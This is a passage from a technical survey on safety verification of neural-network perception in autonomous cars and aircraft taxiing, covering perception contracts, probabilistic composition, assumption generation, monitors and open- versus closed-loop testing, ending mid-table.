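Kaur and colleagues used the highway system to illustrate their modular pattern. Their top-level claim is that the car never hits the stationary car if it starts further away than its braking distance. The network specification is that the network never misclassifies the stationary car.

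| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| In the model, the car is safe with any network that never misclassifies the stationary car | A search for collisions with Breach, a falsification tool |
| The samples cover the possible positions well enough to reveal where the simple function predicts errors | The coverage of the sampling method |
| The real network classifies all the pictures from those positions correctly | Tests on the pictures |
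| The real network makes no errors anywhere else | None (undeveloped) |
| The model matches the real car, sensors and road | None (undeveloped) |

The strict specification makes the first claim simple to establish. All detectors that never misclassify the car behave identically in this scenario, so one simulation with a perfect detector represents every network that meets the specification. The claims about the real network become harder to establish.

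The fourth claim requires the simple function to be a *safe approximation*, meaning that the network is right wherever the function predicts it will be. Measurements by Dreossi and colleagues suggest that this is unlikely, because their functions disagreed with the networks on 9% and 17% of the test pictures. Some of these disagreements may be false alarms, where the function predicts an error that the network does not make, but a single network error that the function fails to predict is enough to refute the claim. Kaur and colleagues call for new techniques to support the claim.

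They also let only the stationary car's position vary, in two dimensions, and leave out brightness. But all three collisions in the table occurred at a brightness of 0.2. A case built for a brighter picture might miss these errors, and its conclusion would apply only to that brightness. The undeveloped model-validity claim would have to cover brightness, the brakes, and how closely generated pictures resemble real ones.

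### Why "no misclassification" is the wrong requirement

Three of the six errors in the table were harmless, and so was Inception-v3's isolated error. A network that made only such errors would fail the specification even though the car stayed safe. An obvious improvement would be to require correct classification only in the region of uncertainty. Engineers could relax the requirement further by allowing the network to miss an object in some frames as long as it detects the object in time in a later one, as in the stopping-distance calculation for pedestrians.

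Testing also cannot establish that the specification holds, because positions vary continuously and a test covers only finitely many of them. The conversion from distances to settings implies that the distance scale covers 200 metres. The range from 30 to 60 metres, where the camera matters, is 15% of that, so only about 150 of the 1000 evenly spread samples fall there. These 150 have to cover all combinations of distance, sideways position and brightness, so an isolated error could easily lie between them.

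*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a weaker requirement, called a *perception contract*, that permits harmless errors. For each state, the contract specifies a set of estimates that the perception system may return. The set must be large enough to include what the network actually returns, at least in part of the environment, and small enough that the controller keeps the car safe whichever estimate it receives.

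But even with a well-chosen contract of this kind, contract-based methods ensure safety if the network meets the contract but cannot measure how safe the system is if it does not. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out this limitation in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* and propose a probabilistic framework instead. A network trained on examples will usually break its contract occasionally, so engineers need a way to calculate how safe a system is when its contract holds only most of the time.

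### Contracts that hold most of the time

Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool for such calculations. A contract in their tool consists of an assumption and a guarantee, and a run satisfies it if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. The user supports each contract with one of three kinds of evidence:

- simulated runs, from which the tool calculates a lower bound on the share of runs that satisfy the contract, at a chosen level of confidence
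- a proof in the theorem prover Lean, which shows that every run satisfies it
- an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification, with a probability and a confidence that the user supplies

To combine two contracts, the tool uses the following rule.

```
contract A holds in at least p1 of runs, with confidence c1
contract B holds in at least p2 of runs, with confidence c2
------------------------------------------------------------
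both hold in at least p1 + p2 − 1 of runs,
with confidence c1 × c2
```

Suppose that the perception system satisfies its contract in at least 95% of runs and the brakes satisfy theirs in at least 99%, each with 99.9% confidence. In the worst case, the perception failures (at most 5% of runs) and brake failures (at most 1%) occur in different runs, so both contracts hold in at least 94% of runs. The confidence in this bound is 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8%. If the failures were independent, the bound would be 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05%, so the worst-case assumption lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points.

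The result is about safety only if someone also proves the second premise of the component-level rule, which here is that the system is safe in every run where both contracts hold. Both probabilities must also refer to the same distribution of runs. For example, SMIRK's detector tests used pictures from a parked car, so this rule could not simply combine their error rates with a failure rate for the brakes of moving cars.

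### The braking case study

Vin and colleagues apply the tool to a simulated car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. The simulated car measures this distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The perception contract requires the median to be within 10 centimetres of the true distance. They prove in Lean that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. They assume that the speedometer is accurate and that full braking slows the car as specified in at least 99% of runs.

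They also assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's accuracy when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate too, even if the camera is wrong. These cases make up 35% of the simulated conditions and need no testing, so all the tests can be run on the other 65%.

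In those conditions, the tests showed that perception met its contract in at least 93.34% of runs. Weighting the two parts gives

0.35 × 100% + 0.65 × 93.34% = 95.7%

for perception as a whole. The tool reports 95.59%, because it counts both parts within one sample instead of treating the 35% as exact. After subtracting 1% for the brakes, it concludes that the whole car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. The weights depend on how common rain, snow and narrow cars are. If the guarantees applied to only 10% of conditions, the same calculation would give 94.0% for perception.

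### Comparisons at equal testing time

Vin and colleagues compare this result with a baseline that ignores the manufacturers' guarantees and spends the same eight hours testing under all conditions. In their second case study, a drone has to fly along a wall in the wind without coming within a metre of the wall or the ground. It must also move closer to either surface whenever it is far away.

| | Braking car | Drone |
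|---|---|---|
| Conditions covered by the assumed guarantees | 35% | 53% |
| Result of the baseline | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Result with the guarantees | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence in both results | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For the car, 15 minutes of testing with the guarantees gave a better result (93.27%) than eight hours without them.

Only the drone's baseline tests the system as a monolith, although Vin and colleagues describe both baselines that way. The assurance case that the tool generated for the car's baseline shows that the tests checked the perception contract. Of 3594 completed runs, 220 broke the 10-centimetre limit, and the tool counted each as a possible failure of the whole car. An error of 11 centimetres will rarely bring a car too close to the one in front. Vin and colleagues do not report how many runs came within 5 metres. If none had, a direct test of the whole car would have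 supported a figure of 99.8%, far above either result in the table. The decomposition may therefore have made the car look much less safe than it was, because the perception contract is stricter than safety requires.

The drone gives a fairer comparison. The baseline simulated 1752 flights and the analysis with guarantees simulated 1738, with no failures in either. The analysis with guarantees also counted another 1980 sampled scenes as passes because the guarantees covered them. This roughly doubled the number of passes and so halved the largest failure rate consistent with the results, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

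The comparison leaves out the work of establishing the guarantees. A manufacturer has to test its sensor, and if the specification is wrong, the tool will still count the affected scenes as passes. Someone also has to write the Lean proofs, some of which Vin and colleagues call highly non-trivial. Neither case study contains a trained perception network. The car's camera is modeled as the true distance plus random noise, and the drone's position estimates as its true position plus errors. The results show how the calculation works, but not how hard it would be to find a good contract for a real network. Vin and colleagues also leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

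### Failures with a shared cause

The addition rule still holds when failures share a cause, because it already assumes the least favourable overlap between them. If the brakes fail only in snowstorms that also blind the sensors, both kinds of failure happen in the same runs, so at most 5% of runs in the earlier example would go wrong instead of 6%. Where every component has to work, a shared cause reduces the total number of failed runs.

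The opposite is true of backup components. Suppose that each of three distance sensors is wrong in 1% of cases, and that whenever two or more are wrong, they err in the same direction and make the median wrong too. If the errors are independent, the median is wrong in about 0.03% of cases. Now suppose that the errors always come in pairs, and that each of the three possible pairs fails together in 0.5% of cases. Each sensor is still wrong in 1% of cases, but the median is wrong in 1.5%, which is 50 times as often as with independent errors and more often than any single sensor.

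Measuring each sensor separately cannot distinguish these two situations. An engineer who wants to claim that a backup sensor makes the system safer has to test the sensors together, under conditions that might affect several of them at once. Vin and colleagues do this for conditions outside the guarantees, by testing the median rather than the individual sensors. But a joint test in simulation can reveal only the shared causes of error that the simulator includes. Their simulated camera has the same noise in all weather, whereas rain and snow would often degrade a real camera along with the laser.

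Errors in the evidence can also share a cause. Vin and colleagues multiply the confidences because they assume that all the pieces of evidence are independent. Dropping that assumption would barely change the result, because adding the two doubts of 0.1% also gives a confidence of 99.8%. A more serious problem is that two tests in the same simulator are both exposed to its mistakes. If the simulator draws rain unrealistically, both results may be wrong in the same way. The confidence figures do not include this possibility, which belongs under the model-validity claim.

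### What has to be redone after retraining

Developers retrain perception networks often, and Vin and colleagues point out that even a small change can invalidate an analysis of the whole system. With a component-level argument, part of the work remains valid. The table shows what would happen in the three studies if developers retrained the camera network and changed nothing else. For the third study, it assumes a real network in place of the simulated camera.

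| Study | Still valid | To be redone |
|---|---|---|
| Dreossi and colleagues | Simulations with the two artificial detectors, and so the region of uncertainty | Search for misclassified pictures, the simple function, replays |
| Kaur and colleagues | Search for collisions with a perfect detector | The simple function and all claims about the network's errors |
| Vin and colleagues | Lean proofs, manufacturers' guarantees, figure for the brakes | Tests of perception outside the guaranteed conditions |

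In the third study, the proof for the guaranteed conditions holds for any camera network, because the radar and laser determine the median under those conditions. But all eight hours of simulation tested the remaining conditions with the old camera network. After retraining the network, developers would therefore not have to redo the proofs, but they would have to repeat all the simulation. They would save more testing time when changing a part that they had verified by proof, such as the controller.

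Even then, the old test results may no longer apply. A controller that brakes earlier changes the distances and angles from which the camera sees other cars, which may change the perception system's failure rate even if that system is unchanged. A proof that covers every possible run does not have this problem.

Repeated testing also weakens the statistical evidence. If developers test twenty versions of a network, each with 99.9% confidence, there is up to a 2% chance that at least one result is too optimistic. Choosing the version with the best result makes them more likely to pick a version whose result is too optimistic. They can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on new runs. Dreossi and colleagues want to use errors found by falsification to decide what to add to the training data, but once a network has trained on a picture, recognising it is no longer evidence that the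 network will recognise similar cars.

Sometimes the contract needs revision. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that contracts record the units, coordinate systems and meaning of everything that passes between components, and that developers update the contracts along with the network and its training data. Suppose the old network reported the distance to the rear bumper of the car in front, but the new one is trained on distances to that car's centre. The new network could meet a contract that requires its output to be "within 10 centimetres of the true distance" and still report about 2 metres more than the bumper distance the controller expects.

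## Aircraft taxiing: deriving the network's specification from the system

Boeing has developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the aircraft takes a 360-by-200-pixel colour picture, from which a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. Conventional software then chooses a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

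TaxiNet has 24 layers, five of them convolutional. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran it on 11,108 pictures from Boeing and found an average error of 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading. Boeing wants the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. These figures do not show whether an average error of 1.2 metres is small enough to keep the aircraft within those limits.

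### Why nobody can specify the right answer for a picture

TaxiNet should report the aircraft's true position and heading, but this requirement is hard to turn into a specification for the network. A network specification has to refer to the network's own inputs, which are 216,000 colour values per picture. Stating the correct output for each picture would require a formula that calculates position and heading from pixels, and anyone who had that formula could use it in place of the network.

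The same position also produces many different pictures, depending on the light, the weather and the condition of the camera, and there is no established way to describe them all.

The perception contract for the highway car avoided this problem by comparing the output with the true distance, but someone still had to choose the 10-centimetre limit. The largest error that causes no harm depends on how the controller reacts and how the vehicle moves. Both are much easier to model than a camera, so it should be possible to calculate the permitted errors from them.

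### Computing the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues do this in their paper on assumption generation. They divide the system into two halves and apply the assume-guarantee rule from the first section. The first half contains the controller and the aircraft, and the second contains the camera and TaxiNet. By the rule, the whole system is safe if the first half stays safe whenever the estimates satisfy some assumption, and the second half only produces estimates that satisfy it.

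They analyse the first half alone and compute the *weakest assumption*, which permits exactly those sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. Any camera and network that keep the aircraft safe satisfy this assumption, whereas an arbitrary specification can rule out a good network.

The method needs a model with finitely many states. In the coarsest version, the taxiway has three lanes, with boundaries 2.7 metres on either side of the centre line. The aircraft can head left, straight or right, and the controller's commands are to turn left, go straight or turn right. If an aircraft that is heading straight turns right, it moves one lane to the right and is then heading right. If it now goes straight, it moves another lane to the right, and if it turns left, it straightens out in its current lane. If it turns right again, it exceeds the 35-degree limit.

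The assumption is computed as follows.

1. Check the model with a perfect network. If the aircraft still fails, the controller needs repair. In this case it stayed safe.
2. Allow the estimates to take any value, however wrong, and list every state that the controller and aircraft can enter. Mark the states that violate a safety property as errors.
3. Work backwards from the errors. If the system can move from a state to an error without receiving another estimate, mark that state as an error too, because the network can no longer prevent the failure.
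4. Merge the states that the same sequence of observed events could have produced. If any state in a group is an error, treat the whole group as an error.
5. Permit all sequences that the system can never produce, since they do no harm, and delete the errors. What remains is the assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues extract simpler requirements from the result that apply to single pictures. There are nine possible estimates (three lanes times three headings), and each command follows from three of them.

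| True state of the aircraft | Safe commands | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre lane, heading straight | All three | All 9 |
| Centre lane, heading right | Left, straight | 6 |
| Right lane, heading straight | Left, straight | 6 |
| Right lane, heading right | Left | 3 |

The rows for the left side are the mirror image. In the last row, the network may place the aircraft in the centre lane, because the controller turns left for an aircraft heading right in either lane. On the centre line, any estimate is acceptable for one step. Meeting these single-picture requirements for every picture is sufficient but not necessary for a network to satisfy the weakest assumption.

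The assumptions stay small when the lanes are narrower.

| Lanes | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 7 | 495 | 19 | 0.10 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

The number of layers in TaxiNet does not affect these figures, because the calculation never uses the network.

### A monitor that sees only the estimates

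Păsăreanu and colleagues also want to monitor the assumption at run time and stop the aircraft when an estimate violates it. But the full assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, which TaxiNet is needed to estimate because it is unknown at run time. They therefore compute a second assumption that refers only to the estimates.

In general, a monitor with less information has to forbid more actions. Suppose a gust can push the aircraft one lane to the right whenever it goes straight. After one straight step from the centre, the aircraft may be in the centre or right lane. A monitor with access to the true position could permit another straight step if the aircraft was still in the centre. A monitor with access only to estimates has to forbid it, because from the right lane a second gust would push the aircraft off the taxiway. With enough uncertainty, the monitor may have no safe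 sequence of actions left to permit.

The published model has no gusts. Each command has exactly one effect and the aircraft always starts in the centre, so the commands alone determine where it is. The estimates determine the commands, so the monitor can track the true position by dead reckoning. The sizes in the table fit this explanation. Each assumption has one state for every combination of lane and heading except the leftmost lane heading right and the rightmost lane heading left, which can't occur because the aircraft changes lanes as it turns in this model.

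In the model, the monitor works as well without the aircraft's true position as with it. On a real taxiway, its guarantee would hold only if the aircraft moved exactly as the model predicts. If the aircraft drifted into the right lane while its estimated position was still the centre, the monitor would permit a right turn that took it off the taxiway. A real monitor would need a model that includes uncertainty about the aircraft's movement, which would make the monitor stricter.

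It would also stop the aircraft often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimate from TaxiNet's measured errors that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. With the error frequencies they list, an aircraft that starts on the centre line has about an 8% chance of being stopped by its second estimate. Within the model, the forbidden estimate would have led to a violation in the next step, so these stops are not false alarms.

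### Replacing the network with its error frequencies

The weakest assumption treats all wrong estimates as possible, however rare. The closed-loop study instead asks how often they occur. For each true state, Păsăreanu and colleagues count what TaxiNet reported on the 11,108 pictures. Such a table of true and estimated values is called a *confusion matrix*. This is the one for heading, as percentages:

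| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Five lanes, each 3.2 metres wide, represent the aircraft's position, and TaxiNet picks the correct lane for 62% of the pictures. The paper says that TaxiNet avoids blatant errors such as confusing the left side of the taxiway with the right. This is nearly true of position, where TaxiNet confused the two sides on eight pictures, but it reported an aircraft heading right as heading left on 211.

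They then replace the camera and network with a random choice that follows these frequencies. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. For example, if the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet reports "centre" with probability 0.842 and "heading left" with probability 0.304. The controller turns right if it receives both estimates, which happens with probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. Over all combinations of estimates, the aircraft has a 61% chance of going straight, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left.

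A program called a probabilistic model checker computes how these probabilities change from step to step. The paper shows the results only as graphs, but it also lists the complete model, so we can calculate the numbers.

| Steps from a start on the centre line | Leaves the taxiway | Turns more than 35 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 16% | 19% |
| 40 | 27% | 32% |

These figures are not good enough to certify an aircraft, but the study was meant to show that the method works with a network of any size. The model needs only a count of TaxiNet's outputs, and the program takes less than a tenth of a second for a run of 30 steps.

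The result depends on whether the pictures are representative and the conditions stay the same. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions. They also calculate confidence intervals that allow for the limited number of pictures, but they could not calculate these within two hours for runs of more than three moves.

### Errors that last for more than one step

The Markov chain draws a new error at every step, as if successive pictures were unrelated. But errors tend to cluster, as the pedestrian detector's misses did. Watson and colleagues address part of this problem by building separate models for bright and dark pictures and joining blocks of 20 steps. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly on 91% of the bright pictures but only 54% of the dark ones. The table gives the largest possible probability of a violation within 40 steps when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting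 in the state shown.

| Light in the two blocks | On the centre line, heading straight | At the right edge |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Drawn anew at every step | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The last row shows the older approach, which pools all the pictures. It gives every run from the centre line a risk of about 31%, although the risk is a tenth of that in constant bright light and nearly twice that in constant darkness. The pooled model therefore cannot show that an airport could greatly reduce the risk by using the system only in bright light.

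Pooling changes the average risk much less. The two accuracies and the overall accuracy of 70% imply that about 43% of the pictures are bright. If 43% of runs were entirely in bright light and the rest in the dark, the average risk would be at most 33%, close to the pooled figure.

Within each block, the errors are still independent from one step to the next. Suppose the aircraft is one lane from the right edge and heading right, and TaxiNet estimates its lane correctly but gives its heading as left. The controller then goes straight, and the aircraft enters the outermost lane. If the same error occurs again, the aircraft leaves the taxiway. In the 2023 model, each error has a probability of 10.7%, so the probability of both is 0.107², or 1.1%. If a shadow or a worn centre line causes the first error and is still in view at the next step, the second error is nearly certain, and the probability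 of both is closer to 10.7%.

A confusion matrix cannot distinguish these cases because it discards the order of the pictures. But the pictures used to train and test such networks usually come from simulated runs, so their order is known. Developers could count how often one error follows another and add the previous error to the state of the model.

The 2023 model also assumes that errors in position and heading are independent, which the paper describes as a simplification. In that model, an aircraft that is on the centre line and heading right has a 9.0% chance of being read as on the centre line and heading left. The excerpts that Watson and colleagues publish, which count position and heading together, imply a chance of at most 4.3%. This difference may explain much of the gap between the 2023 model's total risk of 58% over 40 steps and the later paper's pooled 31%, if both use the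 same controller and aircraft model. The independence assumption probably made the aircraft look less safe here, but it could have the opposite effect elsewhere.

The assumption that errors are independent from one picture to the next matters even more for the check that Păsăreanu and colleagues add to the network in the same study. From the activity of TaxiNet's neurons, they derive rules that predict when its output will be wrong. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops the aircraft after ten failures in a row. The check rejects 17.9% of the pictures. Among those that pass, TaxiNet reports 4.8% of rightward headings as left, compared with 10.7% without the check, so the modelled aircraft is safer. In the model, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. But ten pictures taken in quick succession from the same place will be almost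 identical. If one fails, most of the others probably will too, and the system would then stop far more often than the model predicts.

Watson and colleagues can bound the risk of a violation without knowing how the light will change. They look for a condition on the aircraft's state that holds again after every block without a violation, whether the block is bright or dark. If the risk in each block is at most ε, the risk over k blocks is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For any mixture of bright and dark blocks, they prove this with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% over five blocks. For bright light alone, with a stricter condition on the starting state, they prove it with ε = 0.01, and the five-block bound is 4.9%. They warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously because the model of the aircraft is so coarse.

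### Generating the camera's pictures

Neither of these approaches proves anything about how a network responds to pictures. Such a proof needs an observation model, which turns a position into a picture. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained one for the taxiing task. (This Katz is not the author of Reluplex.) They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to generate pictures while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator receives the position, the heading and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent the differences among pictures taken from the same place.

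Joining the generator to the controller network gives a single network with four inputs. A solver can then bound the steering angle for a whole range of positions and headings, over all values of the two additional numbers. The aircraft moves at a constant 5 metres per second according to these equations, where p is the distance from the centre line, θ the heading and φ the steering angle:

```
rate of change of p = 5 × sin(θ)
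rate of change of θ = (5 / 5) × tan(φ)
φ = −0.74 × (estimate of p) − 0.44 × (estimate of θ)
```

The second 5 in the fraction is the distance between the front and back wheels in metres. In the last line, p is in metres and the angles are in degrees, so an aircraft 10 metres from the line and parallel to it steers by 7.4 degrees. Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach from each. With one steering decision per second, every aircraft that starts within 10 metres of the line and 10 degrees of its direction ends up in a small region around the centre within 20 seconds.

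This result applies to a small controller, not to the 24-layer TaxiNet. To make the analysis possible, the researchers reduced each picture from 216,000 values to 128, in a grid of 8 by 16 grey pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) explains that the original image generator was still too complex, so a smaller network trained to imitate it took its place. The proof therefore covers the controller only on pictures produced by this smaller network.

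ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used the same combined network to study the effect of more frequent decisions. The table shows the share of cells from which the aircraft stays on the runway, according to their method.

| Decisions per second | Share of cells found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous control, new method | 84% |
| The same with a wider error margin | 83% |

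The new method fits a linear formula to the network in each cell and adds a margin for the difference between the two. It then analyses the aircraft with the formula in place of the network, so errors no longer build up with each decision. The researchers first estimated the margins from the network's outputs, then used two solvers to check whether the network always stays within them. For about 80% of the cells, neither solver reached an answer, even with a time limit of 12 hours for one of them. In a few other cells the network exceeded its margin by about 5%, so the researchers widened all the margins by 10%. The 83% is therefore the share of cells that are safe if the wider margins are correct, which remained unproved for most cells.

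The generator can produce only the kinds of variation that its training pictures contained and its two additional inputs can express. If those pictures showed no snow, no standing water and no other aircraft across the line, the proof covers none of these. Reducing the resolution also removes small details that the full network might respond to. But unlike error frequencies, the generator lets the analysis cover persistent errors as well as intermittent ones, because the two additional inputs can take any value at every step.

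### Splitting one closed-loop proof into two queries

The combined network still has to go through the loop many times, and the computed sets may grow as they did for the racing car. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) avoid following the loop by starting from an *inductive invariant*. This is a set of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system cannot leave in one step and therefore can never leave.

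The last condition is the hard one, because it involves both the network and the plant. General-purpose solvers struggle with the network, and specialised network solvers cannot handle the plant. Zhou and Tripakis therefore introduce an intermediate condition, which they call a *bridge*:

```
state in the invariant, output computed by the network
    =>  state and output satisfy the bridge      (network query)

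state and output satisfy the bridge, plant moves
    =>  next state in the invariant              (plant query)
```

In the lane example from the first section, the invariant can be the whole lane, from −1 to 1, with N(x) = −0.9x and the next state x + N(x). A first bridge might require only that N(x) lie between −0.9 and 0.9. The network meets it, but the plant query fails because the bridge allows an output of 0.9 when x is 1, which would make the next state 1.9. The program then splits the lane in the middle. If x is between 0 and 1, the output is between −0.9 and 0, so the next state is between −0.9 and 1. The other half is the mirror image. Both queries now succeed, so the vehicle stays in the lane for ever.

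The improved bridge works because it relates the output to the state. Zhou and Tripakis use a small counter to show that a bridge which describes only the output can fail even when the system is safe. Their program starts with one region, uses a network solver to bound the output, and uses a general solver to check whether the plant stays in the invariant. If the check shows neither that the plant always stays nor that it never does, the program splits the region and tries again. If it finds a region from which every step leaves the invariant, this proves that the candidate was wrong.

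The test case was an object moving through a two-dimensional maze. A single query for the whole loop took about 20 minutes for a network with two layers of 56 neurons and exceeded the one-hour limit for every larger network. The split version took less than half a second for the same network and about two seconds for one with two layers of 1024 neurons. It reached an answer for all 18 networks, and in one case showed that the proposed set was not an invariant.

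The bridge serves as a network specification, but the program builds it from the outputs of one particular network, so it may reject a safe replacement network that steers differently. The weakest assumption avoids this drawback because it comes from the controller and aircraft alone.

Zhou and Tripakis did not try the method on taxiing. The small region where the generated-picture analysis ends would be a natural candidate for the invariant, and the combined four-input network is probably not too large. The plant query could be harder than in the maze, since the aircraft's equations contain a sine and a tangent. The method would still not work for TaxiNet itself, because the network query would need a description of the possible pictures.

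### Proving the derived specification for a real network

The derived requirements show which of TaxiNet's errors matter, and developers can use them before training a network. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, Boeing is using them to work out what to require of the network. A developer can test whether the network's estimate for each labelled picture is among the permitted ones, rather than requiring the exact position, and can perhaps train the network with the same relaxed target.

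Păsăreanu and colleagues did not prove that TaxiNet meets these requirements. In 2023 they considered such a proof infeasible because of the network's size and the lack of a mathematical model of the camera and its surroundings. More basically, the measured errors show that TaxiNet does not meet the requirements, so no solver could prove that it does. When the aircraft is in the right lane and heading right, the only safe command is a left turn. With the frequencies listed in the paper, and treating position and heading errors as independent, TaxiNet's estimate would produce a different command about a quarter of the time.

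*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) accounts for the network's uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the network's output into a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The controller may then take only actions that are safe for every state in the set. The paper tests this shield on a version of the taxiing task with a small simulated robot, five lanes and three headings. Unlike the estimates-only monitor, the shield does not rely on dead reckoning, but the chosen probability holds only for pictures that resemble those used to calibrate it.

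Work on proofs has continued with the small network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both include the check on the linear formulas as a benchmark for solvers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses taxiing to test how realistic generated pictures are, comparing the positions that the perception network estimates from them with those it estimates from real pictures not used to train the generator. This is a better test than visual resemblance because a convincing picture can still lead the network to a different estimate. The paper runs its verification only on an emergency-braking system, which it describes as the benchmark that remains open. Taxiing may count as solved for the network with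 128 grey pixels, but none of these studies proves that the 24-layer TaxiNet gives a permitted estimate for every picture a camera could take from a given position.

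## Driving networks tested on recorded data and in closed loop

With TaxiNet, ordinary software does the steering. *End-to-end* driving networks instead turn camera pictures directly into a steering angle or a planned path for the next few seconds. Developers usually test such a network first on recorded data, comparing its output on pictures from a human's drive with what the human did. Engineers call this open-loop testing because the output has no effect on the next picture. Later, the developers let the network drive in closed loop, usually in a simulator.

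A test on recorded data checks a specification of the network, such as "the average steering error is below 2.5 degrees", while a closed-loop test checks a property of the whole system, such as "the car stays in its lane". A closed-loop benchmark can take hours per network, while tests on recorded data are quick and give the same result every time, so developers would like to predict closed-loop results from these tests. This works only if networks with small errors on recordings also drive safely, which is the second premise of the component-level rule.

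### Equal errors, unequal drift

Suppose a car travels along a straight road at 20 m/s, and its network gets the turning rate wrong by 0.1 degrees per second. The car's drift after 10 seconds, when it has travelled 200 metres, depends on whether the error keeps the same sign.

```
error always to the same side
  heading error after 10 s     0.1 × 10            = 1 degree
  average heading error        1 / 2               = 0.5 degrees
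  sideways movement            200 × sin(0.5°)     = 1.7 m

error changing sides every 0.1 s
  largest heading error        0.1 × 0.1           = 0.01 degrees
  average heading error        0.01 / 2            = 0.005 degrees
  sideways movement            200 × sin(0.005°)   = 1.7 cm
```

The average size of the error on recorded data is 0.1 degrees per second in both cases. But a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so the steady error takes it out of the lane after about 7 seconds.

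The calculation assumes that nothing corrects the drift, but a good network steers back. Suppose it turns the car back by 1 degree per second for each metre the car is off centre, and by 1.2 degrees per second for each degree the car points away from the lane's direction. The car then drifts only until the correction cancels the steady error, which happens 10 centimetres from the centre.

Recordings of a careful driver cannot show whether a network steers back to centre, because they contain hardly any pictures taken from half a metre off centre. On pictures from the centre, a network that makes this correction gives the same output as one that does not. In a simulator, a network that does not make the correction lets the car drift to places the recordings never covered. Its errors there may be larger and push the car further away, which engineers call *compounding error*. According to the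 survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), recorded data tests the network in the states that the human driver reached, while closed-loop testing tests it in the states that the network itself reaches.

### Traffic that does not react, and good plans that differ

Other road users in a recording repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the network does. Suppose the network brakes at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s for a shadow that the human driver ignored, with another car 20 metres behind. The network's car stops within 12.5 metres, but the recorded car continues at 10 m/s and hits it after about three seconds, although a real driver would probably have braked.

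Tests on recorded data can also make an unsafe maneuver look safe. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that cutting in narrowly may look safe as long as the other car keeps to its recorded path. On the road, the other driver might brake or swerve and cause a different collision.

Comparing the network's plan with a human's driving also penalises good plans. If the human passed a parked van with a metre to spare, a plan that leaves 1.5 metres and a plan that leaves only half a metre both have an error of half a metre, although the second is worse.

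A network can score well on recorded data without any information about the road. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best results on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Presumably this worked because cars mostly continue what they are already doing.

### Three steering networks tested both ways

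Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, ran an early controlled comparison of the two kinds of testing on three networks from a 2016 Udacity competition. The networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, compute a steering angle from camera images. On 5,614 images from a real drive, the average error was 0.9 degrees for Autumn, 1.4 for Chauffeur and 1.0 for Komanda.

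Ul Haq and colleagues used a commercial simulator so that both tests could cover the same 90 scenarios, chosen to include every pair of values for 32 features of the road, car, weather and surroundings. For the test on recorded data, the simulator produced pictures along the correct path and labelled each with the correct steering angle. A network failed if its average error was 2.5 degrees or more. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and failed if the car strayed more than about a metre from the lane centre.

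| Network | Closed-loop failures (of 90) | Of these, missed on recorded data | Failures on recorded data (of 90) | Of these, safe in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 37 | 1 |
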